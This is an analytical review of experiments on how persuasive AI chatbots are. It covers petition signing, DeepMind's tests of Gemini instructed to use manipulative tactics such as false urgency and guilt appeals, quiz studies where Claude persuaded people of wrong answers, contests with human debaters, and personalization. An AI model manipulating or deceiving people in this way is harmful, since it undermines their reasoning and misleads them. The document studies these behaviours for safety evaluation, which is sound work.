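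The model's instructions are one likely reason. In the *Levers* experiments, researchers told the AI to change people's opinions of a policy. Here they told it to get a signature, so any change of opinion was a by-product.

The comparison group discussed artificial sweeteners and then saw a petition that no one had talked to them about. The treatment group had spent several minutes on the petition's subject with a chatbot that urged them to sign. The measured effect therefore combines the AI's arguments with the effects of attention to the subject and a direct request. *When Consumers Do Not Recognize "Benign" Intention Questions as Persuasion Attempts* (Williams, Fitzsimons and Block, 2004) found that asking people whether they intend to do something can change what they later do, because they don't see the question as persuasion. The influence weakened when people learned that it was. A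 comparison group that received a one-sentence invitation to sign would show how much the rest of the conversation adds.

The rise from 12.8 to 19.7 percentage points has no single clear explanation, because the team changed two petitions, most of the models and most of the instructions between experiments. The instruction to supply facts about the issue appeared in both experiments, and its effect on signing rose from about 12 to 16.2 percentage points, so the new instructions can't account for the whole increase.

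### Persuading people and mobilizing them

Hackenburg and colleagues found that shifts in attitude were concentrated among people who did not already support the petition, while the AI's effects on behavior, such as signing it, were concentrated among those who did. In the first experiment, prior supporters were those who had rated their agreement above 5 out of 7.

Political scientists distinguish persuasion, in the narrow sense of changing someone's mind, from mobilization, which means getting people who already agree to act. Gosnell's registration cards were an attempt at mobilization, since many of the people they led to register presumably already thought voting was worthwhile.

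Attitude surveys and counts of signatures can each miss responses that the other records. For example, Anna and Ben might both discuss the petition on trees with the chatbot. Anna's rating rises from 2 to 4 out of 7, which a survey would record as a large change of attitude, but she is now only undecided and doesn't sign. Ben has never got round to signing anything, but he signs when the chatbot suggests it. A survey would miss his response because his rating has always been 7 and cannot rise.

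Ben's case suggests that the whole pattern may have occurred because supporters had no room left on the scale. Hackenburg and colleagues checked for this and concluded that the scale's limit did not cause the difference. However, their analysis of supporters and non-supporters was exploratory, meaning they had not committed to it before seeing the data.

Older research gives reasons to expect such a difference. *Matching the Intervention to Its Intended Outcome* (2025) proposes that when an audience's beliefs conflict with a message, targeting those beliefs may have more impact than targeting attitudes or behavior. Facts would then suit Anna, but Ben already accepts the case for protecting trees, so another fact about them gives him little new reason to act.

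Actions also differ in what holds people back. In Fishbein and Cappella (2006), the intention to have a colonoscopy depended almost entirely on norms, meaning what people thought others did or expected of them. The intention to exercise regularly depended on attitudes and on self-efficacy, a person's confidence that they can do something. A chatbot might therefore greatly improve people's attitudes toward colonoscopies but lead few of them to book one.

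The division between supporters and others also limits how far the signing result generalizes. Established charities ran these petitions, mostly for causes that many people probably favor, such as protecting trees or helping disabled children. An AI promoting an unpopular cause would have far fewer supporters to mobilize, and might get far fewer signatures even if it changed just as many opinions.

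### Do attitude effects predict effects on action?

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude more broadly that experiments on attitudes may be a poor guide to which models and methods change behavior. Part of their evidence comes from comparing experimental conditions. In the first experiment, they combined five models with three kinds of instruction and measured the effects of each of the 15 combinations on support and on signing. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across these conditions and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment.

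These correlations describe chatbots, and they leave open whether individuals who support a petition are more likely to sign it. The two questions can have different answers. Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026), in *The Bots of Persuasion*, assigned 360 people to chatbots with different personalities, each raising money for an invented wildlife charity. People's trust in the chatbot and their view of its competence predicted their donations. Yet the pessimistic chatbots, which people trusted less and thought less competent, tended to bring in more. (The donations came from a virtual €10, and the overall combination of personality traits had no detectable effect on them.)

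With so few conditions, the correlations in the petition experiments are very imprecise. The usual 95% interval for a correlation *r* across *n* conditions is

$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{arctanh}(r) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

The 95% confidence interval for the correlation is −0.47 to 0.55 in the first experiment, which has 15 data points, and −0.60 to 0.79 in the second, which has eight. A correlation would have needed to exceed about 0.51 in the first, or 0.71 in the second, to be statistically significant. Hackenburg and colleagues are right that they found no evidence of a correlation, but they have too few data points to support their further claim that the effects are uncorrelated.

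The signing rates in the first experiment were also noisy, with standard errors of up to 2.4 percentage points, because each condition had about 430 people. If the true effects on signing were all within a few percentage points of each other, most of the observed differences between conditions would be due to chance, and nothing could predict them well.

The results for different instructions are better evidence, because the team assigned the instructions at random. In the first experiment, telling the model to provide facts about the issue raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a random choice from 200 other persuasive instructions. But it raised signing by about 12 percentage points, compared with about 13 for the other instructions. In the second experiment, for which the researchers had registered this comparison in advance, the same instruction was among the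 best for changing attitudes but the worst of eight for signing. It raised signing by 16.2 percentage points, compared with an average of about 20 for the others.

Participants' reports of how much they learned are consistent with this result. In the first experiment, conditions in which people reported learning more produced larger changes in attitude, with a correlation of 0.87 (interval 0.65 to 0.96). The correlation between reported learning and signing was −0.15 (−0.62 to 0.39). The two intervals do not overlap, even with only 15 conditions. The second experiment gave similar correlations, 0.85 and −0.16, but both are much less certain because it had only eight conditions.

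The information-heavy conversations raised signing by 16.2 percentage points, which is a large effect. They may have done worse than the others simply because the chatbot used more of its turns on evidence and fewer on getting the signature. Several other strategies dealt directly with taking action. One had the model help people plan when, where and how they would act, which raised signing by 21.2 percentage points. Another led people from shared values through small verbal commitments to a pledge, and raised it by 20.6 points. A model free to choose among all the strategies did best, raising it by 23.7 points.

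Hackenburg and colleagues note that the effects on signing fell within a range of 7.5 percentage points, while the effects on support varied more than tenfold, from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations. They infer that the choice of strategy could matter considerably more for attitudes than for behavior. However, the ratio is so large mainly because the smallest effect on support is close to zero. In standard deviations, the effects on signing covered a range of at least 0.15 and the effects on support a range of 0.23, a much smaller contrast.

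All eight strategies raised signing by at least 16 percentage points, so most of the effect may come from something they shared, such as the request or the time spent on the subject. Research on human-written messages also finds that wording and structure matter little. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reports a typical correlation of about 0.10 between a design choice and persuasiveness. The option that works better on average can still do worse in a particular case.

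An older review, *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (O'Keefe, 2021), provides the best evidence against treating attitudes and actions as separate problems. It compared the results of 317 studies of 22 ways of varying a message. The relative effectiveness of the messages was strikingly similar whether a study measured attitudes, intentions or behavior, and intentions were an especially good guide to behavior. Hackenburg and colleagues cite this review among works showing that effects on attitudes and behavior do not always correspond, but its main conclusion supports using effects on attitudes to predict effects on behavior.

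The two findings can both be true if attitudes are a fair guide to behavior for most variations in a message but a bad one for the choice between informing people and asking them to act. Two experiments with one kind of action are not enough to overturn a pattern from 317 studies, though none of those studies can have tested the models used in the two experiments. For now, a ranking of chatbots by attitude change is weak evidence of how they would rank on signatures, especially when one chatbot argues about the issue and another urges people to act.

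### DeepMind's nine experiments

Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people. They ran one experiment on each of three topics (public policy, finance and health) in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. In each experiment, about a third of the participants read one-sided cards and the others talked with the model for at least five turns. The researchers gave the model a hidden goal in every conversation, such as winning support for a policy. They also told it to use specific manipulative tactics in some conversations, and in the rest they instead told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation.

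Afterwards, participants could make two commitments. The first cost nothing, and the second involved part of the money they expected from the study.

| Subject | Opinion, rated from 0 to 100 | Commitment in principle | Commitment of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Support for a policy, such as police use of live facial recognition | Anonymously sign a petition | Donate from a bonus (£3 in the UK) to a civic group |
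| Finance | Division of a hypothetical £1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one | Consult a financial adviser | Stake an extra £1 on the chosen division |
| Health | Preference between two dietary supplements | Consult a health adviser | Give up some of a bonus for a trial of the chosen supplement |

The results below combine the three countries. The shares for belief flips include only people who began on the opposite side from the persuader, and the shares for strengthened beliefs include everyone else. The odds ratios are for the model with manipulative instructions, relative to the cards.

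| Outcome | Cards | AI with a goal only | AI told to manipulate | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% | 2.10 (1.64–2.69) |
| Policy: belief strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% | 1.46 (1.17–1.81) |
| Policy: agreed to sign | 34% | 39% | 40% | 1.34 (1.13–1.58) |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% | 1.25 (0.99–1.58) |
| Finance: belief flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% | 3.44 (2.63–4.51) |
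| Finance: belief strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% | 4.76 (3.65–6.21) |
| Finance: sought advice | 17% | 19% | 20% | 1.20 (0.96–1.49) |
| Finance: staked the money | 52% | 60% | 62% | 1.52 (1.28–1.81) |
| Health: belief flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% | 1.42 (1.11–1.82) |
| Health: belief strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% | 1.04 (0.82–1.32) |
| Health: sought advice | 20% | 21% | 21% | 1.07 (0.87–1.32) |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% | 1.16 (0.87–1.53) |

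On each subject, the manipulative model increased belief flips more than it increased either commitment. In public policy, flips rose by 18 percentage points, agreement to sign by 7 and donations by less than 3. The effect on signing was well below the 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points in the petition experiments, although signing anonymously requires less of a participant than giving a name and an email address.

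The difference in instructions may explain this. Akbulut and colleagues told the model to persuade people to adopt a position on the policy, and the petition came up only afterwards. In the British experiments, the model was instructed solely to get the signature. The comparison groups also differed. Slanted cards could also have moved people to sign, while a chat about recycling presumably did not.

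### What counts as success

A belief flip depends only on crossing the midpoint, so a tiny change can count when a large one does not. The rule for strengthened beliefs has a similar problem, because it requires a participant to move at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. A rise from 96 to 98 counts, but a rise from 55 to 75 does not, because the halfway mark is 77.5. A model could therefore change the average rating considerably and score poorly on both measures, or barely change it and score well.

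The measures of commitment partly repeat the measures of belief. In the policy experiments, the petition always matched the participant's final position. A person who ended up opposed to facial recognition saw a petition against it, even if the AI had argued in favor. Akbulut and colleagues define success as signing a petition aligned with the persuader's goal. Each additional participant who switches to the AI's side can therefore count as a success, even if the conversation made nobody more willing to sign petitions.

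The published counts allow a rough estimate of how much of the effect on signing came from people changing sides, if we assume that everyone who began on the persuader's side stayed there. On that assumption, 69% of the card readers finished on the persuader's side, and about 49% of those people signed, or 34% of all card readers. In the group that talked with the manipulative model, 77% finished on the persuader's side. If those people had signed at the card readers' rate, 38% of the whole group would have signed, but 40% did. On these assumptions, changes of side account for about 60% of the effect, and the rest reflects greater willingness to sign among people who agreed with the persuader.

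In finance and health, the definitions don't require an action to follow the AI's advice. A participant who ignored the advice and staked the £1 on their own plan still counted as making the commitment. The extra stakes could therefore reflect greater confidence in investing, regardless of which fund the model recommended. Requests to consult a professional are even harder to interpret, because they might come from participants who trust the AI and want help carrying out its suggestion, or from those who distrust it and want a second opinion.

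Akbulut and colleagues invented all the charities, funds and supplements because it would have been unethical to try to push people into real harm, and they explained the deception afterwards. Participants therefore knew only what they were told by a short description and by the AI or the cards. An AI might have much less influence over someone who already owns a fund or has taken a supplement for years.

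The cards affect the comparison between topics even more. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), DeepMind's summary of the work, says the AI was least effective on health. That is correct by odds ratio, but the manipulative model strengthened beliefs in 59% of eligible participants on health, 56% on policy and 49% on finance, which is the opposite order. The orders differ because the health cards were far more persuasive than the finance cards, strengthening beliefs in 58% of readers, against 17% in finance. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that participants may have found the health cards more convincing because they looked like reviews from other users. For flips, finance ranks first by both odds ratio and percentage.

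The model may also have behaved differently on health, where participants found it less knowledgeable and more repetitive, perhaps because its safety training made it stick closely to the information in its instructions. A neutral-chat control in all three topics would have shown whether the AI was weak or the cards were strong.

Beliefs and actions also failed to match in the comparison between countries. Indian participants made more commitments on policy and health than British and American participants, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. However, the researchers combined the AI and card groups for this analysis, so it shows how people in each country responded to the tasks overall, but not where the AI had the most influence.

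### Manipulative tactics and their effects

Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. Their measures of belief and commitment count any change, even if a good argument produced it. To study manipulation itself, they also counted how often the model used eight tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency.

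The researchers counted manipulative tactics only in the policy experiments. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of replies from the model with manipulative instructions and 8.8% of replies from the model without them. None of the four policy outcomes differed detectably between those two groups. A moderate gain from the manipulative instructions is still possible, because the 95% interval for the difference in belief flips extends to about 9 percentage points in favor of the manipulative model.

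The results for finance and health were less uniform. The manipulative instructions strengthened more beliefs on both subjects and flipped more on health, but they made no detectable difference to any of the commitments. Across all the experiments, stronger attempts at manipulation did not consistently have larger effects on people.

People were less likely to move toward the AI's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt. They were more likely to change their beliefs in conversations where it maligned some group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. These correlations can't show that appeals to guilt backfire, because a model might use them only after a person has started to resist. The researchers also did not correct for the number of correlations they examined.

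A second language model counted the tactics. It agreed with expert labels on about 95% of clear examples, but matched human labels only 57% of the time on a set of harder cases. Such errors would tend to hide any real link between a tactic and its results. They do not affect the comparison of outcomes between the two groups, which relies only on random assignment.

Counting manipulative replies therefore cannot replace an experiment with people in safety testing. But testers still need the count if, as Akbulut and colleagues argue, manipulation wrongs people even when it fails to change their minds.

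### From small actions to costly ones

A model that can persuade people to sign a petition may not be able to persuade them to refuse a vaccine or move their savings. Even among small actions, a conversation may change some and not others. *Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026) randomly assigned 576 Americans to a talking avatar, a text chatbot or no conversation. The avatars included a beluga whale and a likeness of the activist Greta Thunberg. Participants then chose between products in four pairs on a screen, without buying any. On average, those who had talked with an avatar chose the product with less packaging in about 0.5 more pairs than those who had no conversation. The avatars had no detectable effect on willingness to donate to a climate cause or to share information about climate change. The conversations had linked packaging to the environment, so the product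 task tested almost exactly what people had just discussed.

In a simple model, people's readiness to act follows a bell curve, and each person acts if their readiness exceeds a threshold that is higher for more demanding actions. Suppose a conversation raises everyone's readiness by 0.3 standard deviations. If 30% of people would have taken an easy action without the conversation, 41% now take it. If 1% would have taken a demanding action, 2.1% now take it. The effect is 11 percentage points for the easy action and only about 1 for the demanding one, but the number of people taking the demanding action has doubled. If that action is harmful, the doubling could matter a great deal, and an experiment with a few thousand participants might easily miss it.

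The model assumes that a conversation raises readiness just as much when the stakes are high, but experiments with undemanding actions cannot establish this. People who sign a petition on impulse may think for days about an investment, check the claims and talk to their families. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that the actions they studied were relatively undemanding and say that vaccination and dieting remain to be tested. King likewise cautions that what people did in DeepMind's experiments does not necessarily predict what they would do elsewhere. Still, the company uses these methods to test models against an exploratory safety threshold for manipulation.

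The team randomly varied the bonuses in the first petition experiment, which gives a little direct evidence about cost. Across all bonus sizes, the AI raised donations by £0.08, or 4.9% of the money available. When the bonus was £2 or £4, it raised them by £0.12, or about 4%. The AI's effect as a share of the bonus thus fell only modestly at larger sums, but the largest was £4. In a separate contest, Hackenburg and colleagues used real donations to compare AI with professional canvassers.

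Delay is another obstacle. The petition opened moments after the chatbot finished making its case, whereas a voter may have to remember a conversation for weeks and then find time to go to the polls. Delay could therefore change how the strategies rank. Planning when, where and how to act can make little difference when the form is already on the screen, but it might be far more useful for an appointment next month.

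## Experiments that compare AI with human persuaders

In the 2026 contest run by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI moved British opinion 8.2 points further than randomly chosen Prolific workers did, but only 4.1 points further than champion debaters who had practiced against it. An AI's lead depends on the humans' skill and can also change with their pay, their preparation, the medium and the time allowed.

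### From parity to a lead

Most early comparisons used written messages, and AI was about as persuasive as people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 comparisons from seven studies, with 17,422 participants and models ranging from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On average, AI was 0.02 standard deviations more persuasive than humans, a difference that chance could easily explain.

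That average combines very different results. By the usual statistical estimate, about 76% of the variation between the 12 comparisons reflected real differences rather than sampling error. The human side varied as much as the AI side. Nearly half of the participants came from the two experiments by Chen and colleagues, where the human side was only a recorded video. Another of the seven studies measured only how effective people thought a message was.

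No single feature, such as the model or the topic, significantly predicted which comparisons favored AI. A combination of features accounted for 82% of the differences between studies, but a formula with several predictors can fit 12 data points well by chance. The pooled result is best read as a comparison of mostly older models, often limited to one short message, with varied human material.

### Paying people to persuade

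Human persuaders are easier to outperform when they have no incentive to try, so *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) gave both persuaders and their listeners a financial stake. (Other researchers often cite the paper under the name of Philipp Schoenegger, one of its lead authors.) The study recruited 888 people to take a quiz and 354 to act as persuaders. Each quiz had ten questions with two possible answers. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and persuaders earned money when a quiz taker chose the answer they were promoting. The study randomly assigned persuaders to promote the correct or incorrect answer on each question.

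Some quiz takers worked alone, some chatted with a human persuader and some chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic. Those paired with Claude chose the answer their persuader promoted 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for those paired with humans. The gap was 3.5 percentage points when persuaders promoted the right answer and 10.3 when they promoted a wrong one.

Claude looks much better at deceiving than at informing in these figures, partly because fewer people were left to persuade of the correct answer. People working alone got 70.2% of the questions right, so a truthful persuader could improve only the remaining 29.8%. The persuasion rate corrects for this. The rates below come from the published accuracy figures and assume that no one moved away from the promoted answer.

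| Answer promoted | Correct, alone | Correct, with human | Correct, with Claude | Persuasion rate, human | Persuasion rate, Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 70.2% | 78.0% | 82.4% | 26% | 41% |
| Wrong | 70.2% | 62.4% | 55.1% | 11% | 22% |

Both humans and Claude persuaded people of truths more often than of falsehoods. But Claude's advantage over humans was somewhat larger for falsehoods, where its success rate was nearly twice theirs.

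The human persuaders had a financial motive but no training. They wrote an average of 14 words per question, while Claude wrote 70. In an exploratory analysis, Liu and colleagues linked Claude's advantage more to words of complete certainty, such as "absolutely", than to length. However, some other feature of Claude's style that accompanies these words might explain the advantage.

Claude's lead over the human persuaders shrank by about 1 percentage point per question, from about 13 points on the first question to about 4 on the tenth. A one-question experiment would have shown a much larger lead than the ten-question average. The human persuaders' success did not change during the quiz. Claude became less persuasive mainly on questions where it promoted the wrong answer, and people who had confidently resisted one of its falsehoods followed it less often afterward.

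The team then ran a second study with DeepSeek v3. The model was not detectably more persuasive than humans overall, but it led by 6.5 percentage points when promoting wrong answers. This comparison is weaker because the second study had no human persuaders, so the team used the human results from the first study.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed reasoning questions for up to five minutes with an AI or another participant, and learned the correct answer after every conversation. They followed the AI's advice 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time. In a separate experiment without that feedback, people followed an always-wrong AI's advice 48% of the time, but an always-right AI's advice only 38% of the time.

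That last result seems to conflict with the quiz, where people came to distrust a misleading AI. Question difficulty may explain the difference. People working alone got 70% of Liu and colleagues' questions right, so they could often catch a false claim. Jones and colleagues chose questions that students in a preliminary test had answered correctly only 47% of the time, about what guessing would achieve.

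### The contest with expert humans

Hackenburg and colleagues tried to find the best human persuaders they could. They released their results in June 2026 and revised the paper by November. The four experiments, including one on donations, covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

In the first three experiments, people rated one of ten policies, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the pension age. The platform then connected them to a human persuader, a persuasive AI or a neutral chat, without telling them which. Conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. The AI models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and were all instructed to use many facts, the instruction that had worked best in the *Levers* experiments.

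Besides random Prolific workers, the researchers recruited three kinds of skilled persuader: tournament winners, debaters and canvassers. To find the tournament winners, they held a four-round contest among 1,154 Prolific workers before the first experiment and invited roughly the top tenth to face the AI. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. In every group except the random workers, the best persuader won £1,000. Tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, averaging £8 to £10, that depended on how they did relative to the AI.

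| Human group | Persuaders | Hourly pay | Preparation | Effect against neutral chat (points) | AI's lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7–9.7) |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1–7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 8 hours of research, 1.5 of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1–6.1) |
| Coached debaters | 43 of the 56 | £30 | 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5–5.7) |
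| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3–7.5) |

Pay and credentials predicted performance poorly. Amateurs who had won a tournament on this exact task did about as well as professionals earning almost six times as much. Debaters and canvassers were experts at similar tasks, but only the tournament selected people for this one. Debaters may have done better than canvassers because they train to argue about policy with facts, whereas canvassers usually speak to people in person.

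The debaters had also chosen the ten issues, voting for those they expected to argue best. Because the AI argued the same issues, this gave the debaters an advantage only if the issues suited them better than they suited the AI.

For the coached round, debaters could chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person. They could also stop at any point in an old transcript and see what the AI would have written. Their messages grew 19% longer, but their effect rose by only 1.0 point (interval −0.5 to 2.5). How much this narrowed the gap depends on the analysis, because the AI's lead over the uncoached debaters was 4.6 points in one version and 6.0 points in another that estimated the AI's effect separately for each study.

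Hackenburg and colleagues also looked for individuals who could match the AI. They made 318 estimates for 275 people, counting the coached debaters twice, and the highest was 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI. The estimates for individuals are imprecise, however. An elite debater held about 18 conversations, and if changes in ratings have a standard deviation of 19 points, as in the sugar-tax example, a person's average over 18 conversations is uncertain by about 9 points either way. The researchers' statistical model accounts for this noise by pulling each estimate toward the group's average, which makes exceptional people look less exceptional. But if several persuaders had been far better than the rest, the groups' results would have been more spread out than they were. A rare person might still be able to match the AI, but the data give no evidence of one.

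In the first two experiments, people were more likely to drop out when their partner was human, but the AI stayed ahead even under worst-case assumptions about who had left, so uneven dropout does not explain its lead. The lead was 8.7 points among people who were fairly opposed to the policy at the start and 3.7 points among those who were fairly supportive, who had less room to become more supportive.

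### Holding the AI to human length and speed

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared in less than a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. To test how much these differences in length and speed mattered, the researchers added a slowed AI to the coached round, with a target of 51 words per message and a delay of about 92 seconds.

Models obeyed the word limit only loosely, so the team reset it each day. If *E* is the debaters' average message length, *M*ₜ the model's average up to day *t*, and *p*ₜ the share of the planned sample already collected, the next target was

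$$\ell_t = \frac{E - p_t M_t}{1 - p_t}$$

If a model's messages had averaged 60 words at the halfway point and the goal was 51, its target for the next messages would be 42. This equalized average lengths over the whole experiment, though individual messages could still vary.

When the AI was held to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (interval −1.7 to 1.6). The full-speed AI beat the slowed one by 4.2 points.

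The experiment changed length and delay together, so it cannot separate their effects. Participants' ratings suggest that the loss of information mattered more than the wait. The slowed AI scored about 12 points lower than the full-speed AI on both the strength of its arguments and how much people felt they had learned, but only 6 points lower on enjoyment. People also rated the slowed AI as more human.

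The slowed AI might have been more persuasive than the coached debaters if it had used a strategy designed for short messages. It still had instructions to supply facts, a strategy that earlier experiments had tested with much longer replies. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, while the debaters made between 4 and 5, yet the two were equally persuasive.

Whether speed counts as persuasive ability depends on the purpose of the comparison. A regulator worried about a chatbot's effect on the public has no reason to discount its speed, because the public will use the chatbot at full speed. For a researcher asking whether AI has found arguments or techniques beyond human reach, this test provides no evidence that it has.

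Even the slowed AI was much more persuasive than an ordinary person. It matched debaters whose effect was 9.7 points, while random laypeople had an effect of 4.7 points. The debaters and laypeople took part in different experiments, but both experiments used the same neutral chat as a baseline. By this indirect comparison, speed and length account for all of the AI's lead over the best humans but only about half of its lead over ordinary people.

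However, text chat probably exaggerates the importance of speed. At the debaters' pace, a 294-word reply would take nearly nine minutes to type, but only about two minutes to say at a normal 150 words a minute. An AI on the telephone could not speak much faster than that without becoming hard to follow. The platform also slowed the human persuaders by blocking copying and pasting, to keep out AI-written text, and by preventing them from typing while they waited for a reply. A campaign worker who texts voters, by contrast, can send prepared paragraphs. The revised paper acknowledges that these rules may have held the human persuaders back.

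### Raising real money

The fourth experiment measured donations, using a task that favored the canvassers. Their firm, AppcoUK, had raised money for Save the Children from 2016 to 2023, and 18 of its canvassers asked participants to give that charity part of a £1 bonus from the study. The AI, Claude Opus 4.6, had instructions to explain in concrete terms what a donation achieves.

According to the revised paper, the AI raised donations by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus (about 21 pence per person) compared with a neutral chat, and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 points (about 7 pence). The June version gave 17.2 and 6.4 points. The AI was well ahead in both versions, but the claim that it was "three times as effective" is less certain than the difference in pence, because the ratio depends heavily on the canvassers' effect, which was estimated imprecisely. In the June analysis, the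 interval for that effect ran from 0.0 to 12.8 points, and the AI's lead was 10.8 points. With that lead, the AI would be more than six times as effective if the canvassers' true effect were 2 points, but only about twice as effective if it were 12.

The result shows that the AI's lead extends beyond opinion ratings. It is also consistent with the petition experiments, where an AI trying to get signatures increased donations by only 4.9% of the bonus. An AI told to raise money raised several times that share, though the model and the charity also differed.

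Participants rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven fundraising techniques in the questionnaire, including six that it had no instructions to use, such as helping people plan when and how to give. The AI may have used these six anyway. But people who have just enjoyed a conversation, or given money after it, might rate everything about their partner more highly, so the ratings are weak evidence of what the AI did differently.

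Participants in the experiment could give at most £1, from a bonus they had only just received. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, argues that the paper overstates the result, because giving away a fraction of a pound may not resemble a real decision to donate. The canvassers' own record supports this objection. AppcoUK's team raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors, or about £36.50 per donor, and skill at persuading people to give that amount might be of little use when the limit is £1. The effect was also no longer detectable in a follow-up months later.

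### Persuaders outside the contest

In these experiments, every persuader had a listener who was already paying attention. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, calls this "easy-mode persuasion", because a real canvasser must first stop people from shutting the door. Part of what canvassers learn over 10,000 conversations may be how to get people to listen, a skill the experiments did not measure.

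The persuaders and listeners were also strangers to each other, so the experiment did not test friends, relatives, doctors, priests or employers, much of whose influence comes from who they are to the listener. A doctor can examine a patient and is accountable for bad advice. A friend has built up trust over years and will still be around if the advice turns out badly. The revised paper acknowledges that the AI may not have the same advantage over persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts. Researchers could test this by recruiting pairs of friends and randomly assigning one member of each pair to discuss a policy with the friend, a stranger or an AI.

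The right human baseline depends on how the AI would be used. An organization that hires low-paid workers to post political comments would be replacing people like the random laypeople, so the 8.2-point lead is the relevant one. For a charity choosing between AI and its usual fundraisers, the canvassers are the better comparison. Linch sets out a broader scale that runs from the median person through the median professional to the best humans alive, and includes skills such as building relationships and shaping mass opinion. Linch places current AI between the median person and the median professional, because he gives more weight to its apparent lack of influence in the world than to its victories in experiments. The contest tested only a small part of that range of skills, so its results and Linch's assessment can both be right.

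The 2026 contest also did not include salespeople, but other research has compared them with older AI systems. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2019 study by Luo and colleagues in which an AI telephone caller sold loan renewals as well as proficient human callers did. When the AI began by disclosing that it was an AI, its success rate fell by 80%. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure experiment, a label made no detectable difference, but those participants already knew that they were talking with a chatbot. The 2026 contest did not tell people whether their partner was an AI or a human, or ask which they believed it was, so it cannot show how much of the AI's lead would remain if people were told.

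Choi and colleagues tested a more demanding request, repaying an overdue debt. A Chinese lender randomly assigned some late borrowers to AI callers for the first few days and others to human callers. By day 5, the AI callers had collected less than the human callers, and the gap equaled 12% of the overdue balance. Human callers then took over the AI's cases and narrowed the gap to 0.8% by day 30, but it barely shrank over the next 11 months. On the first call they answered, borrowers were 21 percentage points less likely to promise payment to an AI than to a human, and those who promised an AI were less likely to keep the promise.

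This AI followed a script, sorted borrowers' replies into seven categories and spoke in an obviously synthetic voice. The data end in 2023, so the result is weak evidence of how current models would perform. The design is still useful for future studies because it compared AI with professionals working in their usual medium, tested a request that people did not want to grant, and tracked their payments for a year.

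## Experiments that vary personalization

Human persuaders adjust what they say to the person in front of them, and a language model could do this for millions of people at once. Estimates of how much this helps seem to disagree sharply, mostly because they use different units and comparison groups. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, reported that GPT-4 with six facts about its opponent raised the odds of agreement by 81%. In the *Levers* experiments, giving models personal information added 0.43 points.

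### Facts, profiles and conversation

Researchers use "personalization" for three things. A model can receive facts about someone, such as their age, party or current opinion, before it writes. It can write for a psychological profile, for example by producing a phone advertisement for extraverts. Or it can adapt during a conversation. If someone objects that a sugar tax would hurt poor families, a chatbot can answer that objection without knowing anything else about them.

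In almost every chat experiment, the chatbot adapts to what the participant says, even in groups that the researchers call "non-personalized". These experiments therefore measure the added effect of giving the chatbot information in advance, and that information can overlap with what it learns during the chat. In the first *Levers* study, the personalized models received the participant's first rating and a written explanation of it. Participants who have just written that explanation may well repeat it in the chat, where a non-personalized model would receive it too.

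The conversations in *Levers* were longer than the static text, so comparing the two does not isolate the benefit of adaptation. To control for length, researchers could show some participants the replies that a model wrote for someone else, but those replies would soon stop making sense.

### Debating GPT-4

Salvi and colleagues had 900 Americans hold ten-minute online debates on propositions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person debated either another participant or GPT-4. A computer chose their side at random, so many people argued for a view they did not hold. Some opponents had access to the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

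The table compares each kind of opponent with a human who had no personal information.

| Opponent | Change in the odds of greater agreement with the opponent (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Human with personal facts | −15.7% (−42.2% to +23.0%) |
| GPT-4 without personal facts | +21.9% (−16.2% to +77.3%) |
| GPT-4 with personal facts | +81.2% (+26.0% to +160.7%) |

The 81.2% combines the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4 and the effect of giving GPT-4 the facts. Dividing the odds ratio with the facts by the odds ratio without them isolates the second effect. This gives 1.812 ÷ 1.219 = 1.487, so the facts raised GPT-4's odds by 48.7%.

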